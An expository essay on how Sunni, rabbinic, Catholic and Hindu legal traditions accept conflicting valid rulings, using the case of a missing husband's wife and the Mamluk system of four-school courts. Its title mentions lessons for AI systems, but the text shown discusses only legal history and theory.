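# How religious legal traditions let one authority serve many legitimate rulings, and what AI systems can learn from them

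## How can one religious law contain several valid rulings?

Sunni Islamic law, rabbinic law, Catholic moral theology and Hindu law are bodies of rules for conduct that their followers trace to God or to sacred texts. The rules cover prayer, diet, marriage, debt, inheritance and crime. Scholars derived most of the rules from the texts, and outside the Catholic Church no single office could settle a disputed point for everyone. Scholars with the same texts and similar training reached opposite answers, which they taught to students and wrote down. In time all four traditions accepted many of these answers as legitimate, so a question about what the law required could have two valid answers.

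### The four traditions

Islamic jurists start from the Quran and from reports of what Muhammad said and did. Where these leave a question open, they look to the agreement of earlier scholars and argue by analogy, and some also give weight to local custom. From the eighth century onward, their followers gathered into schools. A school (*madhhab*) is a lasting body of legal doctrine with its own founder, texts and method. Sunnis, who are most of the world's Muslims, recognise four schools, named after their founders: Hanafi (Abu Hanifa, died 767), Maliki (Malik ibn Anas, died 795), Shafi'i (al-Shafi'i, died 820) and Hanbali (Ahmad ibn Hanbal, died 855). Most people follow the school of their region, such as Hanafi in Turkey and India or Maliki in North and West Africa. The schools accept one another as orthodox, and jurists within each school also disagree.

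Rabbinic law developed from the Torah. The Mishnah, which rabbis compiled around 200 CE, arranges legal teachings by subject and often records opposing opinions and who held them. The Talmud, which survives in a Palestinian and a longer Babylonian version, adds several centuries of debate about the Mishnah. Later scholars, including Maimonides in the twelfth century and Joseph Karo in the sixteenth, wrote codes to tell people what to do in practice, but disagreement continued. Karo's code mostly followed Sephardic authorities, so Moses Isserles of Kraków added notes wherever Ashkenazi custom differed, and printers have set the two side by side ever since.

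Catholic popes and councils can settle doctrine, but they left many practical questions open, such as whether a particular loan was usury. From 1215 every adult Catholic had to confess to a priest at least once a year, and the priest had to judge on the spot whether an act was a sin and how serious it was. Theologians wrote manuals of cases to help confessors, but the manuals conflicted. An answer counted as a "probable opinion" if it had enough reasons or reputable authorities behind it to be worthy of approval. "Probable" in this sense did not refer to numerical chance.

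Hindu writers use the word *dharma* for duty, right conduct and law together. The Sanskrit literature on it begins with terse manuals from the last centuries BCE, followed by verse treatises under the names of Manu, Yajnavalkya and Narada. The treatises conflict and also give weight to the customs of regions, castes and families, so medieval scholars tried to reconcile the older works in commentaries and digests. On inheritance, different parts of India followed two different medieval works. Under the *Mitakshara*, a son owns a share of ancestral property from birth, while under the *Dayabhaga*, which prevailed in Bengal, he gets nothing until his father dies.

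### Jurists, judges, rulers and lay followers

Islamic law has the clearest terms for the people involved. A mufti is a jurist who answers questions. His opinion (*fatwa*) informs the questioner but is not legally binding. A judge (*qadi*) decides disputes, and his judgment binds the parties whatever school they follow. The ruler appoints judges and can impose a jurist's opinion as general law. A lay follower (*muqallid*) cannot derive the law from its sources and so relies on jurists.

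Fernandes (2002), in *Between Qadis and Muftis*, describes how these roles worked in Egypt and Syria under the Mamluks, a military elite of former slave soldiers who ruled there from about 1250 to 1517. A jurist needed a licence from an established scholar before he could issue opinions. The writer al-Qalqashandi received one in the 1370s that authorised him to teach and give opinions according to the Shafi'i school. Colleagues could also stop a jurist from issuing opinions. Around 1359, Ibn al-Naqqash lost the right to issue them after a hearing on the charge that his opinions departed from Shafi'i teaching. A judge who could not work out the law for himself was supposed to ask a mufti before he ruled. In practice, Fernandes also shows, money and fear of the ruler swayed both judges and muftis.

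An exchange from 1400 shows how clearly people at the time distinguished power from legal opinion. As Timur's army advanced on Syria, an assembly discussed whether the state could lawfully seize a third or a half of the merchants' capital to equip its troops. The judge Jamal al-Din al-Malati replied that the rulers had the power to do this on their own decision, but no scholar could issue an opinion permitting it.

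The other traditions divide advising and judging differently. A rabbi may do both. A Catholic confessor advises and also grants or withholds absolution. In the dharma treatises, the king hears cases with learned Brahmins beside him.

### Three ways for one authority to serve many rulings

A ruler can run courts that follow different schools of law. From 1265, the sultan in Cairo had four chief judges, one for each Sunni school. *Legal Diversity at the Late Mamlūk Court* (Mauder 2021) reports that each judge was expected to rule by the predominant view of his own school, so anyone who knew the judge's school and its books could usually predict his ruling.

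An adviser can serve questioners who follow different schools, but he needs to know more than one body of doctrine. Mamluk patrons sometimes required this. Sultan al-Mu'ayyad Shaykh's endowment deed required the Hanafi scholar who led the endowment's Sufis to know the works of the other schools as well as his own. It is hard for an adviser with this knowledge to use it only for followers of other schools. Mauder translates a conversation in which Sultan al-Ghawri, a Hanafi who reigned from 1501 to 1516, asked his Hanafi chief judge about praying in a court tunic whose sleeves covered the hands. The judge answered that Hanafi authorities found it reprehensible and Shafi'i authorities did not. He then advised the sultan to wear it, since it showed good manners in a ruler.

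Finally, a canon can preserve conflicting opinions. The Babylonian Talmud tells of a three-year dispute between the House of Hillel and the House of Shammai, two rival groups of early rabbis who each insisted that the law followed their own view. In the translation in Posen Library's *Hillel and Shammai*, a heavenly voice declares, "Both these and those are words of the living God," and adds that the law follows the House of Hillel. Students still went on learning the House of Shammai's opinions, and occasionally the law followed the House of Shammai instead. When a woman came home from abroad and reported that her husband had died, the House of Hillel at first believed her only in narrow circumstances, but then adopted the House of Shammai's more generous rule. The Mishnah records both the House of Hillel's original position and the one it adopted.

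These arrangements are under different pressures. A court must give one result to two parties who want opposite things. An adviser usually hears from one person and compels nobody. A canon can keep every opinion indefinitely because someone else has to decide what people do on a given day.

### The wife of a missing man

If a man disappears and nobody knows whether he is alive, his wife cannot remarry while the marriage stands. All the Sunni schools of Islamic law have rules for this case, but the rules differ widely.

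Classical Hanafi jurists held that a missing man's marriage lasts until he can be presumed dead from old age, which they tied to the death of his contemporaries. They disagreed about what age that meant. *If the Husband Abandons the Wife or goes Missing* (Muhammad ibn Adam, 2004) quotes the eleventh-century jurist al-Quduri as setting it at 120 and a later commentator as setting it at 90, which became the working figure. Other Hanafis said 100, or left it to the judge. *Mafqūd and Fasakh in the Writings of Muslim Jurists* (Mahmud and Mokhtar, 2017) calculates that under the highest figure, the heirs of a man who vanishes at 40 wait 80 years. If the age is set at 90, they still wait 50 years. Meanwhile, a judge appoints someone to look after the man's property and support his wife and children from it.

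The rule is more flexible than its reputation suggests. *Traditionalist Approaches to Sharī‘ah Reform*, a dissertation on the Indian Hanafi jurist Ashraf Ali Thanawi (1863–1943), points out that a Hanafi judge may declare a man dead much sooner if he vanished in battle, was gravely ill, or went to sea and never reached shore. When someone young and healthy disappears on an ordinary journey, the judge has no such evidence of death.

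Under Maliki law, a woman whose husband is missing can follow a procedure to remarry. She goes to a judge and proves by witnesses that she was married and that her husband is missing. The judge then does his own search, sending people to the places where the man is likely to be and letters to the places where he only might be. If the search fails, the judge orders her to wait four years, not counting the years she has already spent alone. She then observes a widow's waiting period of four months and ten days, after which she may marry.

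The four-year wait comes from a ruling by Umar, the second caliph, which Malik reports in the book *Divorce* of his *Muwatta*. *Bulugh al-Maram 1117* also gives the ruling, with the widow's period in full. Irsyad al-Fatwa's *Husband Went Missing, Returned After 6 Months*, an answer from a Malaysian mufti's office, lists other Maliki waiting periods. Malik is reported to have set one year for a man lost in battle against non-Muslims. For a man lost in non-Muslim territory, the wait lasts until he would be about 75 or 80, which is close to the Hanafi rule. When Thanawi wrote to Maliki scholars in Medina to ask which rule applied in British India, they told him that it depended on whether anyone could carry out a search. A search was possible in India, so the four years applied. If the wife feared falling into adultery, the wait might be cut to one year. A wife whose husband left no money for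 her support has a separate, quicker route to release.

The two remaining schools fall between these positions. Hanbali jurists consider how the husband disappeared. If he set out for the mosque and never came home, or was lost in the desert, his wife waits four years. If he left on a safe business trip, she waits until he would be 90, or as long as the judge thinks right. Al-Shafi'i held in Baghdad that the wife could obtain her release after four years, but later, in Egypt, he held that she must wait until she was sure of her husband's death.

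*Muslim Women's Right to Marriage Dissolution in the Case of Missing Husband* (Tengku Muda and Mohd, 2015) sets out the arguments on both sides, which the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 had made pressing again. Jurists who refuse a release reason that the marriage is certain and the death doubtful, and that doubt does not cancel certainty. They add that no verse of the Quran frees a wife on this ground, and they cite a report, with a weak chain of transmission, that the Prophet told such wives to be patient until proof came. Their opponents cite the Quran's command to keep a wife on fair terms or let her go with kindness, and the principle that harm must be removed. They also argue by analogy that if a wife may leave an impotent husband, so may the wife of a missing man, since she has lost his protection and support as well as the physical side of the marriage. A sensible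 person could find both sides persuasive, because the husband may be on his way home and the wife may otherwise wait for the rest of her life.

Some of the men did come home. *Women with Missing (mafqud) Husbands* describes two lawsuits of 1857 from the Egyptian town of al-Mansura. In each, a soldier back from the Crimean War found that his wife, believing herself a widow, had married someone else. The judges did not punish the women, who had acted in good faith. On which husband keeps the wife, the authorities scatter again:

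- Abu Hanifa's answer is the first husband, in every case.
- Malik, in the *Muwatta*, says the second, as soon as she has remarried.
- Later Malikis generally say the second only if that marriage has been consummated.
- Irsyad al-Fatwa, replying to a question about a television drama, follows another ruling under Umar's name, which lets the returning husband choose between his wife and the marriage payment. Malik had already noted that people objected to attributing that rule to Umar.

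Hanafi jurists knew that their own rule was hard. Ibn Abidin, a leading Hanafi of the early nineteenth century, cites an earlier Hanafi, al-Quhistani, who saw nothing wrong with giving an opinion by the Maliki rule in time of need. By Thanawi's day, almost all muftis in India did so. Thanawi still thought it best for a wife to keep to the Hanafi rule if she could bear it, and he insisted that anyone who borrowed the Maliki rule meet all its conditions. But if the first husband returned, Thanawi followed Hanafi law and sent the wife back to him, because he saw no pressing need to leave the school on that point. Muhammad ibn Adam, also a Hanafi, reports that contemporary scholars see nothing wrong with following the Malikis there too.

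Jurists called the more lenient of the available rulings a concession, and for a Hanafi wife the Maliki rule is one. If she, her judge or a legislator adopts it on this one question, that is cross-school selection (*takhayyur*). Joining rules of two schools within a single act or transaction is combining (*talfiq*), and seeking out the most lenient ruling on question after question is concession-hunting (*tatabbu' al-rukhas*).

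Under Hanafi law, a woman whose husband vanished at age thirty, in good health and on an ordinary journey, must wait some sixty years to be free of the marriage. The Maliki school, which Hanafis accept as orthodox, would free her a little over four years after a judge gives up the search. If both rulings are valid, it is not obvious why a Hanafi woman may not choose the Maliki one. But if she may, so may every other wife in her position, and the Hanafi rule then binds only the women who would have waited anyway. Choice could weaken the Maliki rule too, because someone who may choose between schools may also want to choose among the parts of a ruling, and take the release without the judge's search or the four-year wait.

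## How can two contradictory rulings both be right?

People who call both the Hanafi and the Maliki rulings on missing husbands "valid" may mean that both are true. They may mean that only one is true but nobody can tell which, so a wife who follows either in good faith does no wrong. Or they may mean that God intended the two rulings for different women. Muslim, Jewish and Hindu scholars defended versions of all three positions, and which position a scholar takes affects how freely a wife may switch between the rulings.

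### Is every qualified jurist correct?

Muslim legal theorists asked whether every *mujtahid* (a jurist learned enough to derive rulings from the sources himself) is correct. *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023) argues that this wording hides the real issue, which is whether a question has any right answer when revelation does not clearly settle it. Even the theorists who said every mujtahid is correct meant only qualified jurists whose conclusions fitted the evidence.

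On the many-truths view, God has laid down no ruling on such a question in advance. God requires the jurist to study the evidence and act on the conclusion that seems most likely to him, so two jurists who do this and reach opposite conclusions have both obeyed. Al-Ghazali (died 1111), the best-known defender of this view, argued that God would not hold people to a ruling without giving them evidence that leads to it, and on doubtful questions the evidence leads able people to different conclusions. Critics objected that one act cannot be both lawful and unlawful. Al-Ghazali answered that lawfulness is a relation between an act and a person. Nobody sees a contradiction, for example, in allowing a starving man to eat carrion while forbidding it to a well-fed man.

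This view makes it hard to say what the jurist is looking for. Someone who weighs evidence normally assumes that it is evidence of something, but on this view there is no ruling to find until the jurist has reached one. Some defenders replied that the jurist aims at the ruling God would have made, even though God made none. This comes close to conceding that there is a right answer.

On the one-truth view, God has a ruling on every question, and a jurist who misses it is wrong but blameless. According to *The Classical Juristic Debate*, most scholars held this view, but they also thought nobody can be certain which answer is correct, so the conflicting conclusions of qualified scholars who do their best all deserve respect. They relied on a saying of Muhammad that a judge who does his best earns two rewards if he is right and one if he errs. The word "errs" makes little sense unless there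 is a right answer. Al-Ghazali replied that a judge can err about facts, for instance by awarding property to the wrong claimant, while doing exactly what God requires of him. This explains a trial with lying witnesses well, but it is less convincing for a pure question of law, such as how long a missing man's wife must wait to remarry.

The one-truth view also has a weakness, because the true ruling seems to make no practical difference. A jurist who cannot identify it has to act on his best judgment, and the other side says God asked nothing more of him.

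One-truth and many-truths theorists both appealed to the direction of prayer. Muslims pray facing the Kaaba in Mecca, and travellers far from it have to judge the direction from the sun, the stars or the wind. If two travellers disagree, each must face the way he thinks right, and neither should follow the other in prayer. One-truth theorists argue that the Kaaba stands in one place, so at least one of the travellers is facing the wrong way. Many-truths theorists answer that God commands a distant traveller only to face where he judges the Kaaba to be, and both have done so. The schools also disagree about a traveller who later learns for certain that he faced the wrong way. Hanafi jurists count his prayer as valid, while the prevailing Shafi'i view is that he must pray again.

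The comparison is useful because it separates finding the correct answer from doing one's duty, but it does not show that legal questions have a correct answer. As Living Islam points out, finding the direction of Mecca takes empirical knowledge, and a jurist may have no special skill in that. The thirteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Qarafi thought that Malik himself had relied on an empirical mistake about when lunar months begin. A good map would settle the travellers' argument, but nothing comparable would tell a judge whether a wife must wait four years or sixty.

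Modern accounts disagree about how many Sunnis held each view. A Shi'i survey, *ijtihad takhtiah or taswib*, attributes the many-truths view to most Sunni scholars, while *The Classical Juristic Debate* reports the reverse. The Encyclopaedia Iranica suggests one reason for the confusion. Theologians of two rival schools, the Mu'tazilites and the Ash'arites, adopted the many-truths view to justify the conflicting rules of Sunni jurists. Shi'i theorists replied that every legal question has only one correct answer and presented their own law as certain by comparison, so they had a reason to treat the theologians' position as the Sunni one.

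In practice the two views often have the same result. A stock example in the theory books is a husband and wife who are both mujtahids. The husband divorces his wife in ambiguous words. By his reasoning the divorce is revocable and he may take her back, but by hers it is final and she must refuse him. They can't settle the matter themselves, whether both are correct or only one is and neither can prove it. The theorists therefore send them to a judge, whose decision binds them both.

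### The words of the living God

In the Talmud (Eruvin 13b), a heavenly voice calls the teachings of both the House of Hillel and the House of Shammai "the words of the living God", and then rules for Hillel. The Talmud asks why the House of Hillel won if both are God's words. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the answer is that its members were "agreeable and forbearing", taught the other House's opinions along with their own, and even put the other House's first. In a passage that Sefaria sets beside the story, the philosopher David Shatz asks what kind of God says contradictory things, and how the winning view is better if both are true.

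It is also odd that the Houses needed a voice from heaven, since rabbinic law already settled disagreements by following the majority. *Disagreement and Truth*, a lecture series by the Israeli rabbi Abraham, takes its explanation from the Tosafists, French and German commentators of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In their account, the House of Hillel had more members but the House of Shammai had sharper ones, and the two disagreed about whether a majority meant most people or most wisdom, so they could not settle the matter by a vote.

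Medieval and modern rabbis have read the voice's declaration very differently. The boldest reading comes from the Tosafists and from Yom Tov of Seville, known as the Ritva, who wrote around 1300. As Abraham quotes him, the Ritva says that when Moses went up to heaven he was shown 49 facets for forbidding and 49 for permitting, and that God left the decision to the sages of each generation. On this reading both Houses are right, and there may be no objectively correct answer. Another Talmudic passage gives this reading some support. In the version in Sefaria's *Swimming in the Sea of Talmud*, a student asks how anyone can learn Torah when some scholars permit what others prohibit, and the reply is that "they were all given from one Shepherd". But the Ritva called his explanation correct as homily and added that the full truth involved a secret.

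Bednarsh's *Halakhic Pluralism (2)* summarises the position of Moshe Feinstein (1895–1986), a leading authority for Orthodox Jews in America. Feinstein held that only one opinion is correct in theory, but that any opinion reached through proper use of the legal process is correct in practice. This resembles the one-truth view in Islam, but puts more emphasis on what the mistaken scholar gets right. The drawback is that people may spend their lives following a ruling that is correct in practice but differs from what God intended.

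The eighteenth-century scholar Hayyim Joseph David Azulai, or the Chida, quotes a harsher interpretation, in which only one opinion is correct and the other is valuable because studying it helps people understand the correct one. This explains why students still learn the House of Shammai's rulings, but not how an opinion useful only for contrast could become law. The House of Hillel later adopted one of those rulings, in the case of the woman who came home from abroad and reported her husband's death.

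Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, took a middle position. He held that when there are real reasons both to permit something and to forbid it, each will prevail in some circumstances, because small differences between cases can change the law. The Maharal of Prague (about 1520–1609) added that no one person can see every side of a question, so God arranged for scholars with different temperaments to argue. Bednarsh finds Rashi's pattern in later codes, which often forbid an act but permit it where someone would otherwise lose money.

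The best evidence for the middle course is Gittin 6b, the other place where the Talmud uses the phrase. Two rabbis disagree about whether a fly or a hair made a man in the Book of Judges angry with his concubine. The prophet Elijah reports that God cites both rabbis and explains that the man found a fly and overlooked it, then found a hair and got angry. Both opinions are true because each describes part of what happened. But the opinions in many legal disputes don't fit together this way, such as when one rabbi rules that a woman whose husband vanished ten years ago is free to marry now and another rules that she is not.

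The earliest history of the phrase does not support any one reading. Simon-Shoshan (2021), in *These and Those Are the Words of the Living God, but …*, traces it to a reworking of an older rabbinic text, probably around the third century. The Jerusalem Talmud, which generally supports the view that there is a single truth, cites the phrase only for the ruling in favour of Hillel and plays down the part about God's words. The Babylonian Talmud affirms both halves and adds the story about the winners' good manners. Pluralists can therefore cite the Babylonian Talmud and monists the Jerusalem Talmud, although the Babylonian version also includes the ruling for Hillel, which supports the monist reading.

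Abraham thinks the pluralist reading is a mistake. He relies on Joseph Karo, who wrote the sixteenth-century code and asked whether good character could be a reason to decide the law in someone's favour. Karo answered that good character helped the House of Hillel reach the truth, because people who listen to their opponents and state the opposing case first weigh the arguments better. On this account, the Talmud's remark about manners concerns method, and the law follows Hillel because Hillel was more often right. The House of Shammai also had sound reasons but gave them the wrong weight. Two people can similarly agree that chocolate is tasty and fattening and still disagree about whether to eat it.

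Abraham also argues that pluralism refutes itself, because a pluralist must admit that monism is also true. This argument is weak, since one can believe that some legal questions have several right answers without believing it about every question in philosophy. His better argument is that rabbis who decide cases search hard for the answer and fear getting it wrong, which would be strange if no answer were wrong. A pluralist can reply that the rabbis fear doing the work badly, as a jurist on the many-truths view should. But the pluralist must then explain why the rabbis argue as if their colleagues had made mistakes, which is simpler to explain on Abraham's account.

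He also distinguishes pluralism from tolerance. A pluralist leaves other people alone because he does not think they are wrong, while a tolerant person thinks they are wrong but does not coerce them, out of respect for their right to reach their own conclusions. Calling the losing side's teaching "the words of the living God" could express that respect.

### A strict ruling for the strong and a lenient one for the weak

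In Cairo, the Sufi mystic and Shafi'i jurist al-Sha'rani (died 1565) heard preachers tell ordinary people that their prayers were void because they did not follow a particular school. In a passage translated in Dajani's *Ibn ʿArabī's Conception of Ijtihād* (2015), he writes that this drove people to despair, and that he swore not to hold any layperson to one school unless following it was easy for them. Around 1556, in old age, he began to set out in full the theory behind this, which he called the Scale (*mizan*).

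According to the theory, most disputes are between a strict ruling and a lenient one, and God intended both. The strict ruling is for people who are strong in faith and body, and the lenient one is for people who are weak in either. *The 'Scale' of ʿAbd al-Wahhāb al-Shaʿrānī* (2023) adds that al-Sha'rani explained apparent conflicts in the Quran and in reports of Muhammad similarly. He thought Muhammad had usually been speaking to people with different circumstances and abilities, whereas most scholars were readier to say that a later text had cancelled an earlier one.

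*The Relative Lenience or Strictness of the Sunni Schools of Law* (Melchert, 2025) gives examples from al-Sha'rani's longest book on the subject. Three of the four schools' founders require a worshipper to recite the opening chapter of the Quran in every prayer, while Abu Hanifa accepts any passage. Al-Sha'rani applies the requirement to spiritually advanced people, who can find the whole Quran in the chapter's seven verses, and lets beginners recite something else. Sometimes he also finds a middle ruling. Al-Shafi'i does not require someone who has been unconscious to make up any missed prayers, Ahmad ibn Hanbal requires them to make up all of them, and Abu Hanifa requires it only if the person was unconscious for less than a day and a night.

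The Scale and the legal theorists' many-truths view both treat conflicting rulings as correct, but for different reasons. The theorists held that no answer exists until a jurist reaches one, which leaves it unclear what jurists are looking for. Al-Sha'rani avoided this problem by holding that God gave two answers from the start. These answers don't contradict each other because they apply to different people, just as a doctor can prescribe different doses to two patients without contradicting herself.

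Al-Sha'rani drew a fisherman's net to explain how jurists found these rulings. A large ring at the top stands for the source of the law, and the rings below it stand for the founders' opinions. Each wider row after that stands for later scholars who built on the row above. Every ring connects to the source, so every opinion in the net is correct. A jurist who breaks with his own school's principles has left the net and follows his own desires. Al-Sha'rani believed that the founders were saints who could see the source directly, and that some of them deliberately took the lenient ruling and left the strict one to others.

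A reader who does not share al-Sha'rani's trust in mystical vision has little reason to accept that last claim. It also fits badly with how jurists argued, since the followers of each school criticised the others. Dajani shows that al-Sha'rani took much of his theory from the Andalusian mystic Ibn Arabi (died 1240), who had been more cautious. Ibn Arabi allowed that the founders might not know that their opinions were inspired, and might therefore doubt themselves and criticise one another.

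The theory works best for worship, which mainly concerns one person and God. It is harder to apply when a ruling affects two people, as al-Sha'rani noticed. Abu Hanifa lets the recipient of a gift take possession without the giver's permission, while the other founders require it. His rule is lenient for the recipient and strict for the giver, so if both are weak, the Scale doesn't determine which ruling applies. The four-year wait for a missing husband raises the same difficulty, since it is lenient for the wife and strict for a husband who returns in the fifth year.

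Scholars also disagree about how much freedom al-Sha'rani meant to give. Dajani quotes the historian Knut Vikør, who says each Muslim could move freely between the limits the schools had set. But al-Sha'rani also told scholars to give each person the ruling that suited that person's state, whichever founder had chosen it, so the person's condition decides the ruling. *Al-Shaʿrani's al-Mizān* offers a way to connect the two: only the person can judge his or her own spiritual and physical strength, so in practice the only control on the choice is the chooser's honesty. A strong person who pleads weakness breaks the rule, but no one else can easily tell. Al-Sha'rani was not attacking the schools, however. Pagani (2004), in *The meaning of the ikhtilāf al-madhāhib*, argues that he wanted to give their disagreements a basis in the nature of revelation itself.

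### Two commands in the Veda

Hindu scholars faced contradictions in the Veda, their oldest and most sacred texts. Manu 2.14 states that where two Vedic texts conflict, both are dharma, because wise men have pronounced both correct. The next verse gives the example of the daily fire offering, which a householder may make after sunrise, before sunrise, or in the twilight when neither sun nor stars are visible, and the sacrifice is good in every case.

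The Mimamsa school, which specialised in interpreting Vedic commands, worked out when a person could choose between two that conflicted. Its scholars believed that the Veda had no author and contained no mistakes, so they could not dismiss either command as an error. For example, one text says to sacrifice with rice and another says barley. Either grain will make the sacrificial cake, so the sacrificer has an option (*vikalpa*) and may use either. In a starker case, one text says that the priest at an overnight sacrifice takes up a particular cup of soma, a ritual drink, and another says that he does not. He may do either.

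The philosopher Shankara, who wrote around the eighth century, explained why this does not make the Veda incoherent. People can do an action, leave it undone or do it in another way, so a text can make an action optional. It cannot make a fact optional, because a post seen in the dark is a post whatever the observer would prefer. Two contradictory descriptions of the same thing therefore cannot both be true, but two commands can both be good if obeying either one achieves the purpose. This may be the clearest answer any of the traditions gives to how contradictory rulings can both be right. However, it depends on treating a ruling as an instruction. A Muslim one-truth theorist treats a ruling as a report of what God has decided, so the ruling can be false.

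Mimamsa scholars nevertheless treated option as a last resort and listed eight faults in it. When a man sacrifices with rice, he sets aside the barley text's real authority and assumes that the text has none, which nothing in the Veda justifies. If he uses barley next time, he has to restore the authority he set aside and drop the assumption he made. These four faults concern the barley text, and the same four arise for the rice text.

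Mimamsa scholars therefore looked for any reading that would avoid a choice. One text tells priests to say a certain formula at sacrifices, and another tells them not to say it at the after-offerings. If these were a command and a prohibition of equal force, the priest could choose whether to say it there. The scholars instead read them as one instruction to say the formula at every sacrifice except the after-offerings. When texts had unequal authority, the stronger prevailed, so a Vedic text overrode a later treatise such as Manu's. Gautama's early law manual includes this condition, allowing a choice when authorities *of equal force* conflict. Later commentators often assigned each alternative to a different group or situation, which left the individual no choice.

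Even when people had a genuine option, they could be bound by their choice. The *Nyaya Sutra*, an early work on logic, considers the objection that the Veda contradicts itself about the daily offering, because it permits each of the three times but elsewhere condemns people who use them. The *Nyaya Sutra* replies that the condemnation applies to a householder who adopts one time, such as dawn, and then changes to another, such as sunrise.

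### Why valid does not mean optional

The theories do not divide neatly between believers in one truth who forbid choice and believers in many truths who allow it.

On the one-truth view, the wife of a missing man should want the ruling that is most likely to be true, and her wish to remarry is no evidence of what God has ruled. But she is a lay follower who cannot weigh the evidence herself, so a one-truth theorist can consistently let her rely on any competent jurist, including a Maliki. Abraham shows that a one-truth theorist can give the questioner even more freedom. He compares a rabbi to a physician, who explains the options and their drawbacks and then leaves the decision to the questioner, even if the questioner decides badly.

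The many-truths view still limits which rulings a person may follow. It holds that a ruling is correct for the jurist whose honest reasoning led to it, so a jurist may not adopt a colleague's conclusion just because it is more convenient. The wife has done no such reasoning, and for her the Hanafi and Maliki rulings are equally correct. Al-Ghazali still denied that lay followers could pick the most agreeable ruling from the schools on each question. He thought the law existed partly to restrain people's desires, which it cannot do for someone who always follows the ruling she wanted.

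In the story of the two Houses, the House of Shammai's teachings are the words of God and a student should learn them, but the law follows Hillel, so an opinion can be valid even when people may not act on it. According to Feinstein, an opinion is valid in practice because someone reached it by the proper legal process, which does not include choosing it for its result. According to Rashi, the facts of the case determine which opinion applies.

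Al-Sha'rani would ask the wife whether she could bear the long wait, then apply the Hanafi ruling if she could and the Maliki one if she could not. The Hanafi jurist Thanawi gave Indian wives much the same advice in the twentieth century, though he reached it through the doctrine of need. A Mimamsa scholar would first try to show that the two rulings did not really conflict, or that one had more authority. If both attempts failed, he would let her choose and expect her to keep to her choice.

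When scholars call a ruling valid, they mean that a person with the right standing and the right reasons may follow it. They still have to say who has that standing and which reasons count, because two rulings can both be valid without everyone being free to choose between them. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both good rules, but drivers can't choose for themselves which one to follow each day.

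## How did one government run courts of several schools?

Followers of different schools can each pray in their own way, but a lawsuit between them has to be decided under one law. A state that recognises several schools has to decide which judge hears a dispute and whose doctrine he applies. It also has to stop the loser from taking the same dispute to a judge of another school. The Mamluk sultans of Egypt and Syria did this, with mixed success, for two and a half centuries.

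Before 1265 the chief judge in Cairo was a Shafi'i. That year Sultan Baybars appointed Hanafi, Maliki and Hanbali chief judges to serve alongside the Shafi'i one, and in 1266 he reformed the courts of Damascus in the same way. According to Rapoport (2012), in *Royal Justice and Religious Law*, the reform spread to Aleppo, Tripoli, Hama, Safed, Jerusalem and Gaza over the following century. The arrangement lasted until the Ottomans conquered the sultanate in 1517.

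In Cairo the four judges all held court in one college, the Salihiyya, and lived in a corner of it, but Morimoto (2002) notes in *What Ibn Khaldun Saw* that the Shafi'i judge ranked highest and had sole charge of wills and orphans' property.

### One doctrine in each court

Sultans bound each judge, in the decree that appointed him, to the dominant opinion of his own school. The Shafi'i jurist al-Fazari gave one reason for this in 1264, the year before the reform, when he replied to a query from Baybars's camp. He wrote that some of his colleagues did not let a judge of one school rule by the doctrine of another, in case people suspected him of partiality. Al-Fazari thought the administration of justice required this rule, though God's law did not. A judge free to use any of four doctrines can look for the one that lets his friend win. If he is bound to one, a litigant who wants a different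 doctrine has to find a different judge.

The differences between the schools then supplied the flexibility. In 1332 the sultan appointed a Hanbali chief judge for Damascus, and the decree gave as the reason that people there often needed one. It listed what they needed him for:

- sharecropping contracts in which the cultivator supplies the seed, where other schools required the landowner to supply it
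- compensation for someone who had bought a crop that a natural disaster then destroyed
- the marriage of a male slave to a free woman, with his master's permission
- a clause in a marriage contract that stops the husband from moving his wife away from her home town
- the release of a wife whose husband had deserted her and left her nothing to live on
- the sale of an endowment too ruined to benefit anyone. (An endowment is property that its owner has dedicated permanently to a purpose, and normally nobody may sell it.)

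No other school agreed with the Hanbalis on most of these points, though the Malikis also released deserted wives. Decrees for other judges followed the same pattern. A Maliki judge was to accept documents as evidence, let the executor of a bequest also act as guardian to the dead man's orphans, and prosecute heretics. A Hanafi judge was to jail debtors who claimed to be bankrupt. Sultans could not rewrite any school's doctrine, but they could choose much of the law people lived under by telling a judge which parts of his doctrine to apply.

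The decrees are an imperfect guide to what people needed. Rapoport (2005), in *Marriage, Money and Divorce in Medieval Islamic Society*, finds that the clause about the home town had already fallen out of use, because Hanafi and Shafi'i judges had begun to give every wife this protection. The Hanafis changed their dominant opinion. The Shafi'is used a trick in which the wife acknowledged a fictitious debt to a relative, who then asked a Shafi'i judge to stop her, as his debtor, from leaving town. So the decree of 1332 listed at least one Hanbali speciality that other courts could match.

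### Who chose the judge

The person who wanted a ruling often chose which school's judge to ask. Mauder points out that the appointment documents noted each school's specialities, which suggests that the authorities expected people to choose a judge by his doctrine. One woman in fifteenth-century Cairo was caring for her twelve-year-old niece, whose parents had been gone for more than three years. She asked the Hanafi chief judge for permission to marry the girl off, because only Hanafi doctrine let a judge do this for a minor without a father present. The marriage ended badly, and in 1470 the neighbours took the girl to a military officer's court to complain about it.

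The other party could sometimes choose a judge too. Late in the same century, a wife who was living with her husband went to court for a daily allowance in cash. Her husband went to a Shafi'i judge, who ordered him to support her with food and clothing instead.

Officials also chose between courts, and they often wanted the strictest rule. The majority opinion in the other three schools spared a heretic who repented, but the Malikis required death even then, so officials regularly sent heresy cases to Maliki judges. Debt cases went to Hanafi judges because Hanafi doctrine was hardest on debtors. But Sultan al-Ghawri seems to have applied the milder Hanafi standard to most people who neglected their prayers, and only those who also voiced unbelief risked the Maliki one. A system with four doctrines therefore favours whoever picks the court, and is not necessarily lenient to people who cannot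 pick, such as those on trial for heresy.

Judges could also leave cases to other judges. The historian Ibn Khaldun, whom the sultan made Maliki chief judge in 1384, wrote that his colleagues advised him to rule for important people in clear cases and to decline difficult ones. They reasoned that a judge had no duty to hear a case if others could.

### What the missing man's wife could obtain

A wife whose husband had disappeared did best before a Hanbali or Maliki judge. According to Rapoport, she had to testify that he had been gone six months or longer without providing for her, that he had no property the court could use for her upkeep, and that she had been an obedient wife. The judge, who had some discretion over the length of the absence, could then dissolve the marriage. Maliki law also has a four-year wait for a missing man, after which his wife may act as a widow. The six-month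 procedure is shorter because it is based on the husband's failure to support her, and he may still be alive.

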